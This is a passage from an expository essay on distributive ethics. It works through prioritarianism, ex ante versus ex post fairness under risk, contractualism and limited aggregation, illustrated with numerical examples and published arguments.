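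The argument involves no gambles, so neutrality towards risk cannot decide between them. The invariance condition that Maskin used in 1978 could, because it implies that giving everyone the same extra well-being in both outcomes never changes which is better. If everyone gains 10, Ann and Bob have 20 and 12 under X and 16 and 15 under Y. The sum is still higher under X, but the square roots now add up to 7.94 under X and 7.87 under Y, so the prioritarian switches to X and violates the condition. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and shmutils*, uses this principle to argue for the utilitarian sum, although his later work on real changes in well-being gives critics a reason to question it. A prioritarian can reply that she was right to change her mind, because Bob had a strong claim at a level of 2 and has a weaker one at 12.

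## Should the worse off count for more, and is fairness judged before or after the outcome?

In the last example, a prioritarian planner chose Y over X because the square roots of Ann's and Bob's well-being add up to 4.69 under Y and only 4.58 under X. Derek Parfit set out the idea behind her choice in a 1991 lecture and called it the Priority View. *Prioritarianism* (Adler and Holtug 2019) defines it as ranking outcomes by the sum of g(w) across people, where w is a person's well-being and g is a function that always rises with w, but more and more slowly. The square root is one such function.

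Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, prefers a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or log w if γ = 1

Here w is a person's well-being and γ (gamma) sets the degree of priority. If γ is 0, the rule is the utilitarian sum. If γ is 0.5, it ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of well-being, and if γ is very high, it gives the same ranking as leximin. A small gain to someone at level w gets a weight of w^(−γ). With γ at 1, a gain to Bob at 5 therefore counts twice as much as the same gain to Ann at 10. X and Y tie when γ is about 0.34, so even mild priority selects Y.

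These weights have the same form as OMB's income weights but apply to well-being instead of money. If $100 would raise Ann's well-being as much as it would raise Bob's, a utilitarian doesn't mind who gets it, while a prioritarian favours whoever is worse off.

Atkinson's functions require a ratio scale of well-being and a decision about whose level counts as low. Adler applies g to well-being over a whole lifetime. Critics such as the philosopher Dennis McKerlie object that this gives too little weight to short periods of hardship. Under his approach, an old woman in severe pain after a very good life would have a weaker claim than a comfortable man whose life as a whole has gone less well.

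### Priority and equality

Suppose Ann has 10 units of well-being and Bob has 2, and a transfer of 2 units from Ann to Bob leaves them with 8 and 4. A utilitarian is indifferent to this transfer. A prioritarian approves because a gain at Bob's lower level matters more than an equal loss at Ann's higher level, while an egalitarian approves because the gap between them shrinks.

The difference matters if we lower Ann from 10 to 2 and leave Bob unchanged. Someone who values equality for its own sake must call the change better in one respect, even if she thinks it much worse overall. A prioritarian sees nothing good in it, since nobody gains. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism.

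Egalitarians can express their view by weighting people's well-being according to their rank, using what economists call generalized Gini functions. Suppose a planner gives the worst off of three people a weight of 5, the next a weight of 4 and the best off a weight of 2. Cat is equally well off under X and Y, while the other two people are at 2 and 10 under X and at 5 and 6 under Y. If Cat is at 0, Y is better by 32 to 28. If she is at 20, X is better by 90 to 89. A prioritarian ranking can't reverse like this because it satisfies separability, which means that the well-being of people who are equally well off under both options doesn't affect the ranking. According to *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, an encyclopedia article, prioritarians share much with utilitarians, including the view that only well-being matters and the principles of Pareto and anonymity.

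### A coin toss for one prize

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumption that the social ranking satisfies expected utility theory. Suppose a planner must give an indivisible prize to either Ann or Bob, leaving the winner with a well-being of 4 and the other with 0. If the two outcomes are equally good, expected utility theory implies that a coin toss between them is exactly as good as either, so the planner may as well give the prize to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better. His objection also applies to a prioritarian who scores final outcomes by adding the square roots of people's well-being, because the total is 2 whether or not the planner tosses a coin.

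Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide on behalf of others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs, so a planner isn't exempt from expected utility theory. This reply assumes that preferring the toss is irrational, which Diamond denied.

Broome replies that we can keep expected utility theory if we describe the outcomes differently. If the planner gives Ann the prize without a toss, Bob is treated unfairly as well as going without it. Suppose this unfairness lowers his well-being by 1. Then giving Ann the prize yields (4, −1), a total of 3, while a toss yields a total of 4 however the coin lands. The planner can therefore prefer the toss without violating any axiom. But if we could redescribe outcomes freely, we could reconcile almost any preference with the theory. Broome therefore allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational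 to prefer one to the other, which means we need a view about fairness before we can apply the theory.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) compare two views of why a lottery is fair. On the prophylactic view, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism, so it adds nothing if everyone already knows that the planner is impartial. On the distributive view, an equal chance is an equal share of something valuable, which even those who lose have had.

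If chances matter, it seems that a planner who looks only at people's current prospects should toss again once Ann has won, because Bob no longer has a chance. Roger Myerson and Broome, among others, raised this problem. Fleurbaey (2009) reports in *Assessing risky social situations* that Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that a planner may take the past into account, so one toss is enough because Bob has had his fair chance.

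### When both people prefer the gamble

Now suppose the planner has three options.

- The split gamble gives one person 9 and the other 0, and a fair coin decides who gets which.
- The shared gamble puts both people at 9 if the coin lands heads and both at 0 if it lands tails.
- The sure option gives each person 4.

Ann and Bob each expect 4.5 from either gamble and 4 from the sure option. We can assume that these expectations measure how good the prospects are for them, though this again raises the question of whether VNM utility is well-being. Ex ante Pareto then ranks both gambles above the sure option. But however the coin lands, the split gamble leaves one person at 9 and the other at 0. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of their well-being scores this outcome at 3 and the sure option at 4, so she can't both give priority to the worse off in outcomes and satisfy ex ante Pareto.

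| Rule | Split gamble | Shared gamble | Sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: expected total | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Ex ante priority: sum of square roots of expectations | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4 |
| Ex post priority: expected sum of square roots | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Fleurbaey's rule, explained below | 2.25 | 4.5 | 4 |

A utilitarian avoids the conflict by giving no extra weight to the worse off. But she would still choose to give Ann 9 and Bob 0 for certain rather than give them 4 each, even though Bob would have no chance of gaining.

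Ex ante prioritarians apply the square root to each person's prospects. This lets them agree with Ann and Bob about both gambles and favour Diamond's coin toss. However, they must choose the split gamble while admitting that 4 each would be better whether the coin lands heads or tails. Fleurbaey gives a similar example in which climate change either helps people near the poles and harms people near the equator, or does the reverse. Either way, the world ends up much worse off than it would be without climate change. If nobody's expected well-being falls, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless, although she is certain that the result will be terrible.

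### Deciding as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use this problem to argue against ex ante Pareto. In their main example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. Full sight has a utility of 1, a considerable impairment 0.8 and a severe impairment 0.65. The first medicine leaves both boys with the considerable impairment. The second leaves one boy fully sighted and the other severely impaired, and each boy has an even chance of either result. The second medicine gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian who cared only about Adam would choose it, as would one who cared only about Bill.

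Teresa, however, thinks two considerable impairments are better than one severe impairment and one perfect pair of eyes. (With an Atkinson function, this requires a γ above about 1.3.) If she knew which boy would do badly, she would choose the first medicine for his sake. She doesn't know which boy it will be, but she knows she would choose the same medicine in either case, so according to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of full information, she should choose it now. The guardians agree on the second medicine only because they lack this information. If both had it, one of them would object.

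Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply the argument to breast cancer screening. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped the women who would otherwise have been among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a woman's agent should not recommend something that lowers her expected well-being. They suggest that public officials could have considered moving money from other services to make screening more accurate, even if this slightly lowered every woman's expected well-being, because officials also have a duty to distribute health fairly.

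A utilitarian can accept the principle of full information and keep ex ante Pareto. For her, the second medicine is better whichever boy it helps more, because the utilities add up to 1.65 instead of 1.6. The argument therefore shows only what someone who already gives priority to the worse off must give up, not that she was right to give them priority. It also doesn't apply when only Adam needs treatment, since Teresa's choice would then depend on how well the second medicine turned out for him.

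*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the definition of ex ante Pareto is incomplete because a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. In the split gamble, Ann and Bob each expect 4.5, but one of them is "the person who loses the toss", who will certainly get 0. If a prospect must be better for people however we pick them out, the split gamble no longer counts as better for everyone. A defender of ex ante Pareto then has to explain why we should pick people out by name rather than by descriptions like this one. Contractualists face a related question about whether to consider people's complaints before or after they know who will lose.

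### The price of ex post priority

Ex post prioritarians calculate the sum of square roots in each outcome and then take the expected value. Adler defends this approach. He points out that no way of applying a prioritarian function under uncertainty can satisfy all of the following: certain core axioms of consequentialism, the ex ante Pareto principle and the ex ante Pigou-Dalton principle. (According to the Pigou-Dalton principle, transfers like the one from Ann to Bob are improvements.) He keeps both principles for outcomes but gives up their ex ante versions.

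This is harder to accept in the shared gamble than in the split gamble. Ann and Bob both want the shared gamble, and they would end up equally well off whatever happened, yet the ex post prioritarian rejects it by 4 to 3. Fleurbaey asks whether a concern about inequality can justify such paternalism when there is no inequality. The same conflict arises if Ann is the only person affected. She would take an even chance of 9 or 0 over a certain 4, and the ex post prioritarian would think it better if she didn't.

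Michael Otsuka and Voorhoeve argued from cases like this that prioritarians ignore the separateness of persons. When Ann gambles alone, the same person who risks the loss might enjoy the gain, whereas in a conflict between Ann and Bob, one person loses so that another can gain. A prioritarian uses the same function in both cases. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that giving extra weight to the worse off is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, and that the view may instead neglect the unity of a single person's life. McCarthy (2008), in *Utilitarianism and Prioritarianism II*, concludes that ex post priority is too implausible to compete with utilitarianism, and that ex ante priority is defensible, but not for the usual reasons.

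Fleurbaey's rule avoids paternalism when everyone shares the same fate. For each outcome, he finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, called the equally distributed equivalent. If well-being is valued by its square root, the equivalent is the square of the average square root. For 9 and 0, the average square root is 1.5, so the equivalent is 2.25. For 9 and 9, it is 9. The planner maximises the expected equivalent, so she rejects the split gamble and accepts the shared one. Rank-weighted rules can do the same, and Fleurbaey shows that they also respect everyone's expectations whenever the risk cannot change who is better off than whom.

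Fleurbaey's rule violates separability, because the well-being of people unaffected by a choice can change which option it favours. Suppose Ann alone faces a choice between an even chance of 9 or 0 and a certain 4, while Bob's well-being is fixed. If Bob is at 0, the gamble scores 1.125 and the certain 4 scores 1, so the rule favours the gamble. If Bob is at 1, the scores are 2.125 and 2.25, so it favours the certain 4. Even if Bob died centuries ago, a planner would need to know how well his life went before advising Ann. If the planner ignores the dead, her judgement of the same risk can change when somebody dies, which Fleurbaey regards as a serious failure of rationality.

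He also proves that no one averse to inequality can avoid this problem. A planner must rank prospects by a weighted sum of utilities if she meets two conditions. She never prefers an option that is certain to turn out worse, and she respects the expectations of any group whose members share a risk equally while everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk. This result is stronger than Harsanyi's because the conditions are weaker than his premises.

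Another approach counts both a person's outcome and their prospects as part of what they receive. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey combine a person's final well-being with the well-being that person could expect if they existed, and argue for distributing this combination equally. Fleurbaey had earlier rejected averaging an ex ante rule with an ex post rule, because the average would have the drawbacks of both.

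### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Ann and Bob agree about the probabilities in all these gambles, unlike in their bet on the rain. If people disagree about the facts, their unanimous support for a plan may be a much weaker reason to adopt it. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two men who agree to a duel because each is confident he will win. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. If each thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 0.4. But one of them is certain to lose, so the duel lowers their total well-being by 4 whoever wins.

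Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. It can arise when people disagree about both facts and values, and the disagreements cancel out. Suppose two islanders support a bridge to the mainland. One wants more visitors and expects the bridge to bring them. The other wants fewer and expects visitors to leave the same day instead of staying overnight. If they had the same expectations, they would disagree about the bridge. A planner who builds it because both support it will disappoint at least one of them.

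Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. Under their conditions, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and her probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. If she gives the two duellists' beliefs equal weight, she thinks each has an even chance of winning. She therefore expects each to lose 2 and stops the duel, even though both men want it.

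This restriction doesn't affect Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes shared probabilities. Fleurbaey thinks the lesson also applies to Ann and Bob, because they would no longer agree on the split gamble if they knew how the coin would land. But Ann and Bob have made no mistake about the coin, whereas the duellists' probabilities cannot both be right, and if the duellists shared any probability at all, at least one of them would refuse to fight. The duel alone therefore doesn't show that Ann and Bob's agreement carries no weight. That conclusion needs the argument from full information.

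### Deriving a sum from dominance

*Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) derives a sum of well-being without assuming expected utility theory for either the planner or the people affected. Its two main premises are social dominance and individual dominance. Under social dominance, a prospect is better if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty resolves, and better in at least one case. Under individual dominance, a prospect is better if it gives every person at least as good a chance of reaching every level of well-being, and gives someone a better chance of reaching some level.

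The earlier example of the planner with weights of 5, 4 and 2 shows how these premises conflict with egalitarianism. She preferred X when Cat was at 20 and Y when Cat was at 0. The two gambles below are on a fair coin, with her scores in brackets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | X, with Cat at 20 (90) | Y, with Cat at 0 (32) |
| Second gamble | Y, with Cat at 20 (89) | X, with Cat at 0 (28) |

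The first gamble has the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it is better by social dominance. But in both gambles Ann has an even chance of 10 or 6, Bob has an even chance of 2 or 5, and Cat has an even chance of 20 or 0, so the gambles must be equally good by individual dominance. We can satisfy both premises only by accepting separability. The value of an outcome is then a sum with one part for each person, as in Fleming's theorem.

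The premises also justify adding the values on heads and tails. For simplicity, suppose we rank outcomes by total well-being, and a gamble gives X on heads and Y on tails.

1. Replace X with an equally good outcome that gives Ann 12 and Bob 0, and replace Y with one that gives Ann 0 and Bob 11.
2. Move Bob's 11 from tails to heads. He still has an even chance of 11 or 0, so by individual dominance the gamble is as good as before.
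3. Heads now gives Ann 12 and Bob 11, and tails gives them nothing. Replace the outcome on heads with 23 for Ann and 0 for Bob.

We can convert every other gamble on the coin in the same way, and of any two, the one that leaves the larger number is better. This gives the same ranking as expected total well-being, although we never assumed that the planner maximises an expected value.

Egalitarians can reject individual dominance because it implies that the split and shared gambles are equally good. Each gamble gives each person an even chance of 9 or 0, but only the split gamble is certain to produce inequality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rely on the same indifference when they treat Ann's and Bob's fruit as equally good together or apart.

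Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber therefore also prove a version in which the number of people can vary and individual dominance is weaker. The weaker condition covers only people who are certain to exist, and it lets us rearrange their outcomes only by swapping the same states for all of them. By itself, it doesn't require indifference between the split and shared gambles, but it does rule out ranking prospects by expected average well-being. Suppose Ann exists only if the coin lands heads, and then has a level of 1. Bob certainly exists. Under the first prospect he gets 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and under the second he gets 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second is better for him whatever his attitude to risk, and Ann is unaffected, but the expected average is 4 under the first and 3 under the second. Together with the paper's other premises, the weaker condition again leads to a sum, which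 makes the split and shared gambles equally good. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that a reader can take such a theorem as an argument for its conclusion or as a reason to doubt its premises.

Despite the title, their result doesn't favour utilitarians over ex post prioritarians. It yields an expected sum of g(well-being), and Gustafsson and colleagues note that g can give priority to the worse off. An ex post prioritarian can therefore accept all their premises and use the theorem against egalitarians, ex ante prioritarians and Fleurbaey's rule. To refute her, a utilitarian would have to replace individual dominance with ex ante Pareto for expected well-being, which she can reject on principle. The split gamble gives Ann a better chance than the sure option of reaching 9 but a worse chance of reaching 4, so neither dominates. Calling the gamble better for Ann requires weighing a possible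 gain against a possible loss, and the prioritarian denies that a planner must weigh them as Ann would. In the split gamble, she can defend this by noting that one person will end up with 0 while the other has 9. She lacks that defence in the shared gamble, where she must overrule both Ann and Bob about a risk they would face together.

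## May many small claims outweigh one large claim?

A prioritarian gives extra weight to the badly off but still adds up gains and losses across people. Suppose a planner can either prevent one man's well-being from falling from 9 to 0 or give each person in a crowd at 100 a gain of 0.01. A utilitarian sides with the crowd once it has more than 900 members. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being counts the man's loss as 3 and each small gain as about 0.0005, so she sides with the crowd once it has slightly more than 6,000 members. Giving stronger priority to the badly off would raise that threshold, but a large enough crowd would still outweigh the man. Many people think that no number of trivial gains should outweigh one person's ruin, and a few philosophers reject adding across people altogether.

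### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, discusses a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot in which you own a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people on one side.

Taurek imagines that David owns a drug that could save either him or five other people. If we told David that five deaths are worse than one, he could reply, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and Taurek thinks he may keep the drug. But if David may save himself, somebody else who owned the drug could take David's point of view and save him too. Taurek concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five. He also denies that losses add up. Each of the five would lose only his own life, just as a crowd's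 mild headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine.

Taurek accepts the surprising consequence that if you can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, you may save the arm, because its owner could permissibly have chosen to save it. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions the premise behind this, that what we ought to do must be the same as what the arm's owner ought to do. The owner differs from us in that it is his own arm. People may care more about their own lives than about strangers' lives, but a rescuer with no tie to either person does not have this excuse.

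Taurek's point about headaches is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. A rescuer who could save either B alone or both B and C should save both, even though no one would suffer two deaths. Once we accept that C's survival is a further reason to save both, we need an argument for ignoring it when the choice is between saving A and saving B and C.

### One objection at a time

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives the best-known version of contractualism, the view that a principle is right if no individual could reasonably reject it. Unlike Rawls's parties, who choose principles without knowing who they are, Scanlon's know their situations and object on their own behalf. They cannot strengthen an objection by adding other people's to it. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that they also cannot appeal directly to impersonal values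 such as natural beauty.

Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful shocks. We can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury will not get worse if we wait. Scanlon thinks we should free him now however many people are watching, because no viewer's objection to missing part of a match comes close to Jones's objection to an hour of agony. Bertram (2006), in the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted, perhaps not quite seriously, that most people share this view.

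When the stakes are equal, comparing objections in pairs does not settle whom to save. If we can save either A or both B and C, A's objection ties with B's and also with C's. Scanlon nevertheless argues that we must save B and C, because B's claim balances A's and C's claim breaks the tie. If a rule let us save A alone, C could complain that we had decided exactly as we would have if C had not been there. Scanlon concludes, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Thom Brooks, that we could reasonably reject any principle on which the second person makes no moral difference.

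Critics reply that this tie-breaking argument still aggregates claims. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka describes Scanlon's theory as barring any appeal to the combined claims of different individuals. But C's claim breaks the tie only because B's claim is on the same side. Without B's claim, C's would only tie with A's.

C can still complain of being ignored, and a defender of the balancing argument might say that this complaint is C's alone. But Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, shows that the argument relies on what social choice theorists call positive responsiveness, the condition that if two options are tied, one more person's support for either must put it ahead. Taurek's coin toss violates this condition but still treats everyone equally. Muñoz concludes that "each counts for one" does not settle whether more people count for more. Positive responsiveness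 is easy to accept, but a contractualist has to assume it in addition to equal respect. Scanlon later wrote that he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation", a remark that Zhang (2024) quotes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* before proposing another solution.

### Counting only relevant claims

Breaking ties does not help when many people face a serious harm and one person faces a slightly worse one. If we always satisfied the strongest claim, we would have to save one person from death rather than a billion from paralysis. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's answer that numbers matter if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one.

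Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims.

1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim, and two claims compete if we cannot satisfy both.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would be without help.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it.
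4. We should satisfy the largest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Under limited aggregation, we add up claims only after excluding the irrelevant ones. To decide which claims are relevant, Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks when a person may put his own claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. Someone who could either prevent his own paraplegia or save a stranger's life may prevent the paraplegia, so claims against paraplegia are relevant to a claim against death. He may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so claims against headaches are irrelevant to it. Taurek used the same permission to argue that numbers never count, but Voorhoeve uses it only to decide which claims to count.

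He also reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list. Respondents were asked whether any number of cases of paraplegia, or of headaches, could outweigh one young adult's death.

| Can enough cases of paraplegia outweigh the death? | Can enough headaches? | Views that agree | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
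| Yes | Yes | Utilitarianism, standard prioritarianism | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | Aggregate Relevant Claims | 63.9% |
| No | No | Maximin | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | None of these | 0.8% |

The sample is not representative, and Voorhoeve suspects that people interested in aggregation were more likely to respond. But it shows that the combination of "yes" and "no" appeals to more people than the few philosophers who defend it in print.

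### The cycle

Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, uses simple exchange rates to illustrate the difficulties. One death balances two cases of paraplegia, one case of paraplegia balances two lost limbs, and one lost limb balances two lost fingers. Each harm is relevant to harms one or two steps above it, so a lost finger is relevant to a lost limb but not to a death.

A thousand lost limbs then outweigh one death, and a million lost fingers outweigh a thousand lost limbs. But one death outweighs a million lost fingers, because lost fingers do not count against a death. The ranking is circular, like majority voting among Ann, Bob and Cat.

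Voorhoeve's rule gives an answer when all three options are available. The fingers are irrelevant because they compete with a death, so we save the limbs. But if we discover that we cannot save the dying person, the fingers become relevant and we should save those instead. The choice between limbs and fingers therefore depends on whether a third option is available, even though we would not choose it. Critics find it perplexing that a rescuer should spend time finding out whether she could save someone she will not save. They also ask how we respect the dying person by saving some people's limbs instead of other people's fingers.

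Voorhoeve answers with an analogy. You have a spare room and may keep it to yourself, although it would be admirable to take in an asylum seeker. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you have promised to return his hospitality. You may not turn him away just to keep your privacy, but you may do so to house the asylum seeker. His request rules out keeping the room empty, even if he never moves in. In the same way, Voorhoeve thinks, it would be disrespectful to let someone die to save fingers, but not to save limbs.

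The analogy shows that an option we reject can affect what we may do. Tomlin agrees, and adds that we should not expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. A defender of limited aggregation can also describe the options more fully, as Broome did in discussing fairness, and treat "saving fingers while someone dies" as different from "saving fingers when nobody is dying." These replies are harder to make for philosophers such as Larry Temkin, who use limited aggregation to judge which outcomes are better and so must deny that "better than" is transitive.

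If we accept the reply, a planner can no longer rank simply described outcomes once and apply that ranking to every menu. She has no social ordering of the kind that Arrow, Sen and Harsanyi were looking for. A million people will also lose their fingers because of someone she does not help, and they may reasonably ask what he gained from it.

### Mixed groups

Tomlin accepts these replies but rejects rules like Voorhoeve's because of cases in which people on the same side have claims of different strengths. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from losing a finger each, instead of ten people elsewhere from losing a limb each. The crew then learns that one of the 100 is dying. If every claim must be relevant to the strongest claim on either side, the fingers no longer count. Ten limbs outweigh one death, so the crew must turn around, and the presence of a dying person in the group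 has become a reason not to save it.

We could instead compare each claim only with claims on the other side. Suppose we can save either one person from dying or five people from each losing a limb. If a death counts as much as four lost limbs, the five win. Now add three lost fingers to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The three count because they are compared with lost limbs, but the billion don't because they are compared with a death. If a finger counts as half a limb, the dying person's side is now worth five and a half limbs against five, so it wins. Tomlin thinks cases like these are devastating for both ways of deciding which claims are relevant. He also objects that the second way counts some people's claims while ignoring equally strong claims made by others.

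Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends rules like Voorhoeve's against Tomlin. Victor Tadros changes the rule to match claims in order, starting with the strongest. In the lifeboat case, four of the ten limbs match the death, and the hundred fingers outweigh the remaining six limbs, so the crew keeps going. But if each side contains one dying person and one side also contains someone with a sore throat, the deaths match each other and the sore throat determines who lives. Frances Kamm thinks it should not. Hart, in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, argues that neither Tadros's kind of relevance nor the original kind can accommodate Kamm's intuition without giving up others.

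Joe Horton raised a further difficulty in 2018, which Hart restates. We should save one person from death rather than a thousand people from losing a finger each. Suppose 100 people who will each lose a limb join the dying person, and five such people join the thousand. Under some matching rules, we compare the five limbs with the death and the thousand fingers with the hundred limbs. The five limbs outweigh the death and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred limbs, so we would have to switch to the side that gained fewer people. Hart agrees that this is unacceptable, but shows that limited aggregation does not require it.

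He thinks another of Horton's cases is unavoidable. Suppose a hospital makes two separate choices.

- It can save one dying person or five limbs, and chooses the limbs.
- It can save 100 people from paraplegia or a thousand fingers, and chooses the fingers.

If the hospital puts the two losing groups in one ward and the two winning groups in another, any version that avoids the previous absurdity must now favour the losers. This is because each losing group beats a winning group when they are paired differently. The death outweighs the fingers, which are irrelevant to it, and the 100 cases of paraplegia outweigh the five lost limbs.

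Hart replies that values do not always combine by simple addition. A football team with individually weaker players can win because they play well together. But players affect how their teammates play, whereas one patient's paraplegia does not make another patient's death any worse. Merging the wards changes only which claims compete. A hospital that followed such a rule would treat different patients depending on whether it settled the two cases together or separately.

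Horton has also given an argument based on series of decisions. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies that we should reject the principles Horton uses to connect choices made at different times, because they also conflict with common views about what people may do for themselves.

### Health budgets

The economist and philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems treat minor ailments while people die of serious ones, and that few voters complain. Voorhoeve answers that a cold can lead to a dangerous lung infection, and that taxpayers may contribute more to a system that also covers minor treatments. When minor and serious treatments did compete for the same money, the public objected, as he would expect. In 1990, Oregon officials setting priorities for Medicaid, the US health programme for the poor, caused outrage by proposing to rank capping teeth above treating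 potentially fatal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective.

Tomlin objects that most health budgets do not involve competing claims in Voorhoeve's sense. Suppose a hospital has $1 million, two patients need operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could treat any two of these people, so no two individual claims compete. One could instead compare every claim with the strongest one on the whole list, but that creates another problem. Suppose saving a dying person costs almost nothing, preventing lost limbs is very expensive and preventing lost fingers is cheap. The hospital would save the dying person and then have to spend the rest of its budget on saving a few limbs instead of a great many fingers, because a lost finger is too minor compared with the death it had already prevented.

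### Before or after we know the victim

Jones is already in pain, but most policies impose risks on people before anyone knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualists compare the objections people have against their prospects, while ex post contractualists compare the objections people will have against the outcomes.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view using an example in which vaccines could protect a million children from a deadly virus. In the last column below, I assume that the leg impairment is a twentieth as bad for a child as death.

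| Vaccine | Effect | Ex ante | Ex post | Sum of well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with an impaired leg | Worse than 2, better than 3 | Best | Worst |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | Better than 1 | Worse than 1 | Equal best |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | Worse than 1 | Worse than 1 | Equal best |

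Every parent who cares only about their own child's prospects may prefer vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, so Frick thinks we can justify vaccine 2 to each child. We cannot justify vaccine 3 to the 1,000 children who are certain to die. Since vaccine 2 will also kill about 1,000 children, an ex post contractualist sees no important difference between vaccines 2 and 3.

Suppose only a genetic test can show which children vaccine 3 will fail to protect. An ex ante contractualist accepts the vaccine before the test, because each child has one chance in a thousand of being among them, but rejects it afterward. A planner could therefore keep vaccine 3 acceptable by not running the test. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information implies that a contractualist planner should choose vaccine 1 now, because she would choose it whatever names the test revealed. If she can give different children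 different vaccines, she has a better reason to run the test, because she could then save the 1,000 children by giving them vaccine 1.

But the ex post view forbids too much. Suppose a vaccine against a mild illness carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and ten million children receive it. At least one child will almost certainly die, and that child's objection to the vaccine is stronger than any other child's objection to a mild illness. The same reasoning would forbid most roads and flights. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles in fact aggregate, and that the rest would forbid all action if extended to ordinary risky conduct. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the opposite danger, that the ex ante view may become hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. The table partly answers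 this worry, because a planner who adds up well-being is indifferent between vaccines 2 and 3, while an ex ante contractualist is not.

The views also diverge when one person's risk is much larger than everyone else's. Suppose we can either save one identified patient from certain death or remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people. An ex ante contractualist saves the patient, because each of the others has a far weaker claim, although about ten of them will die. An ex post contractualist who lets numbers break ties between equal claims saves the ten. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism explains many, but perhaps not all, of our intuitions about this conflict between saving the most people and saving those most at risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should adopt the ex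 post approach because the ex ante view has such unwelcome implications.

Risk also poses a problem for limited aggregation. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, notes that refusing to trade a life for headaches seems to fit common sense when we have perfect information, but we never have it. Suppose a billion people each drive to a pharmacy for a headache pill and accept a one-in-100-million risk of dying on the way. Each may think the trip worthwhile, and about ten will die. If we judge the trips ex ante, we allow ten deaths for the sake of a billion headaches, but if we judge them ex post, we must tell everyone to stay at home.

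### Comparing without adding

Contractualists still have to compare people. Taurek compares the pain one person would suffer with the pain any other individual would suffer, and Scanlon has to judge that Jones's shocks are worse for him than the interruption is for a viewer. If policy X gives Ann 10 and Bob 2, while policy Y gives them 6 and 5, Ann's objection to Y is 4 and Bob's objection to X is 3. If only the size of a loss matters, Ann's objection is stronger and we choose X, which also has the larger sum. With only two people in conflict, satisfying the larger claim always gives the larger sum. If Cat would also gain 2 from Y, the gains from Y total 5 against Ann's loss of 4, so Y has the larger sum, but Ann still has the strongest single objection.

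Doubling Bob's numbers raises his objection to 6 and reverses the contractualist's choice, just as it reversed the utilitarian's. So the contractualist needs unit comparisons too. If being badly off strengthens an objection, as Voorhoeve assumes, she also needs level comparisons.

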